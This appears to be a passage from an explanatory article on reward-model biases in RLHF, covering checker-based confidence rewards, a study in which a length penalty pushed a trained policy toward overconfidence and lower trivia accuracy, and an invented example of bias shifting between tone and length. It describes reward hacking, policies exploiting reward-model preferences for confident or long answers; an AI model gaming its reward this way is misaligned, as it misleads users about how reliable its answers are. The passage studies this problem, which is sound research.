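These rewards require every answer to be judged right or wrong. A program can do this for a maths problem, but not for advice, a summary or a paragraph on how to detail a car, where an answer may be partly right or simply less useful than another. Many requests to chat assistants are of this kind, which is why RLHF relies on a learned reward model for them.

The checker's errors also affect the stated confidence. If a checker gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, the best confidence to state for an answer that is certainly right is 0.9. Tan and colleagues list this problem among the limits of their work, along with partial credit and questions where the best reply is to say that information is missing.

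A developer could use a reward model as the checker, for example by counting an answer as right when it scores higher than a reference answer to the same prompt, and then apply Brier-1. This would remove PPO-C's push towards 0 and 1. But the policy would learn to predict the reward model's output, and if the reward model scores unhedged answers higher, they would still count as right more often.

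### When the pressure moves to another bias

A correction that removes one bias may leave the policy to exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against Skywork-Llama-8B, and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran λ = 0, 4 and 8 with four random seeds each. The penalty shortened answers as intended, but it also made the policy express more confidence and answer fewer questions correctly on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-form answers. Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions didn't change.

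Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained policy. Skywork-Llama-8B penalises hedges heavily, yet training against it didn't by itself make the policy more confident. According to the paper, the length penalty redirected the policy towards confidence. The penalty may also have had a more direct effect, since dropping hedges is an easy way to shorten an answer.

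In this experiment, correcting for length changed confidence. Correcting for confidence could plausibly change length. As an invented example, suppose a reward model adds 0.2 for a confident tone and 0.2 for a long answer, and β is 0.1. In the reference model, 40% of answers are confident and short, 40% are hedged and long, 10% are confident and long, and 10% are hedged and short.

| | Long answers (%) | Confident answers (%) |
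|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50 | 50 |
| Best policy, both bonuses | 73 | 73 |
| Best policy, confidence bonus removed | 88 | 27 |

Removing the confidence bonus makes answers longer, because hedged answers tend to be long and the reward still includes a length bonus. It also makes the policy hedge more than the reference model did. If tone and length were independent in the reference model, removing the bonus for one would not change the other.

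Testing the reward model on a fixed set of responses can't detect this, since the change appears only in the answers that the trained policy writes. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves more generally that no score computed on fixed responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or moves the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. This limit applies to the RewardBench 2 accuracies of the corrected reward models. The same paper, which shares three authors with the activation study, reviews 30 published corrections for biases in preference learning and finds that none reports enough evidence to rule out the other two outcomes.

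It recommends running each correction with at least two reference policies, either by training them or by picking the best of many sampled answers, and reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery along with correctness. Leng and colleagues did part of this in the PPO-C experiments. They trained policies and measured their accuracy, calibration and chat performance, but didn't report whether the answers became longer or more flattering. The reward model that scored the bare answers also kept whatever other biases it had.
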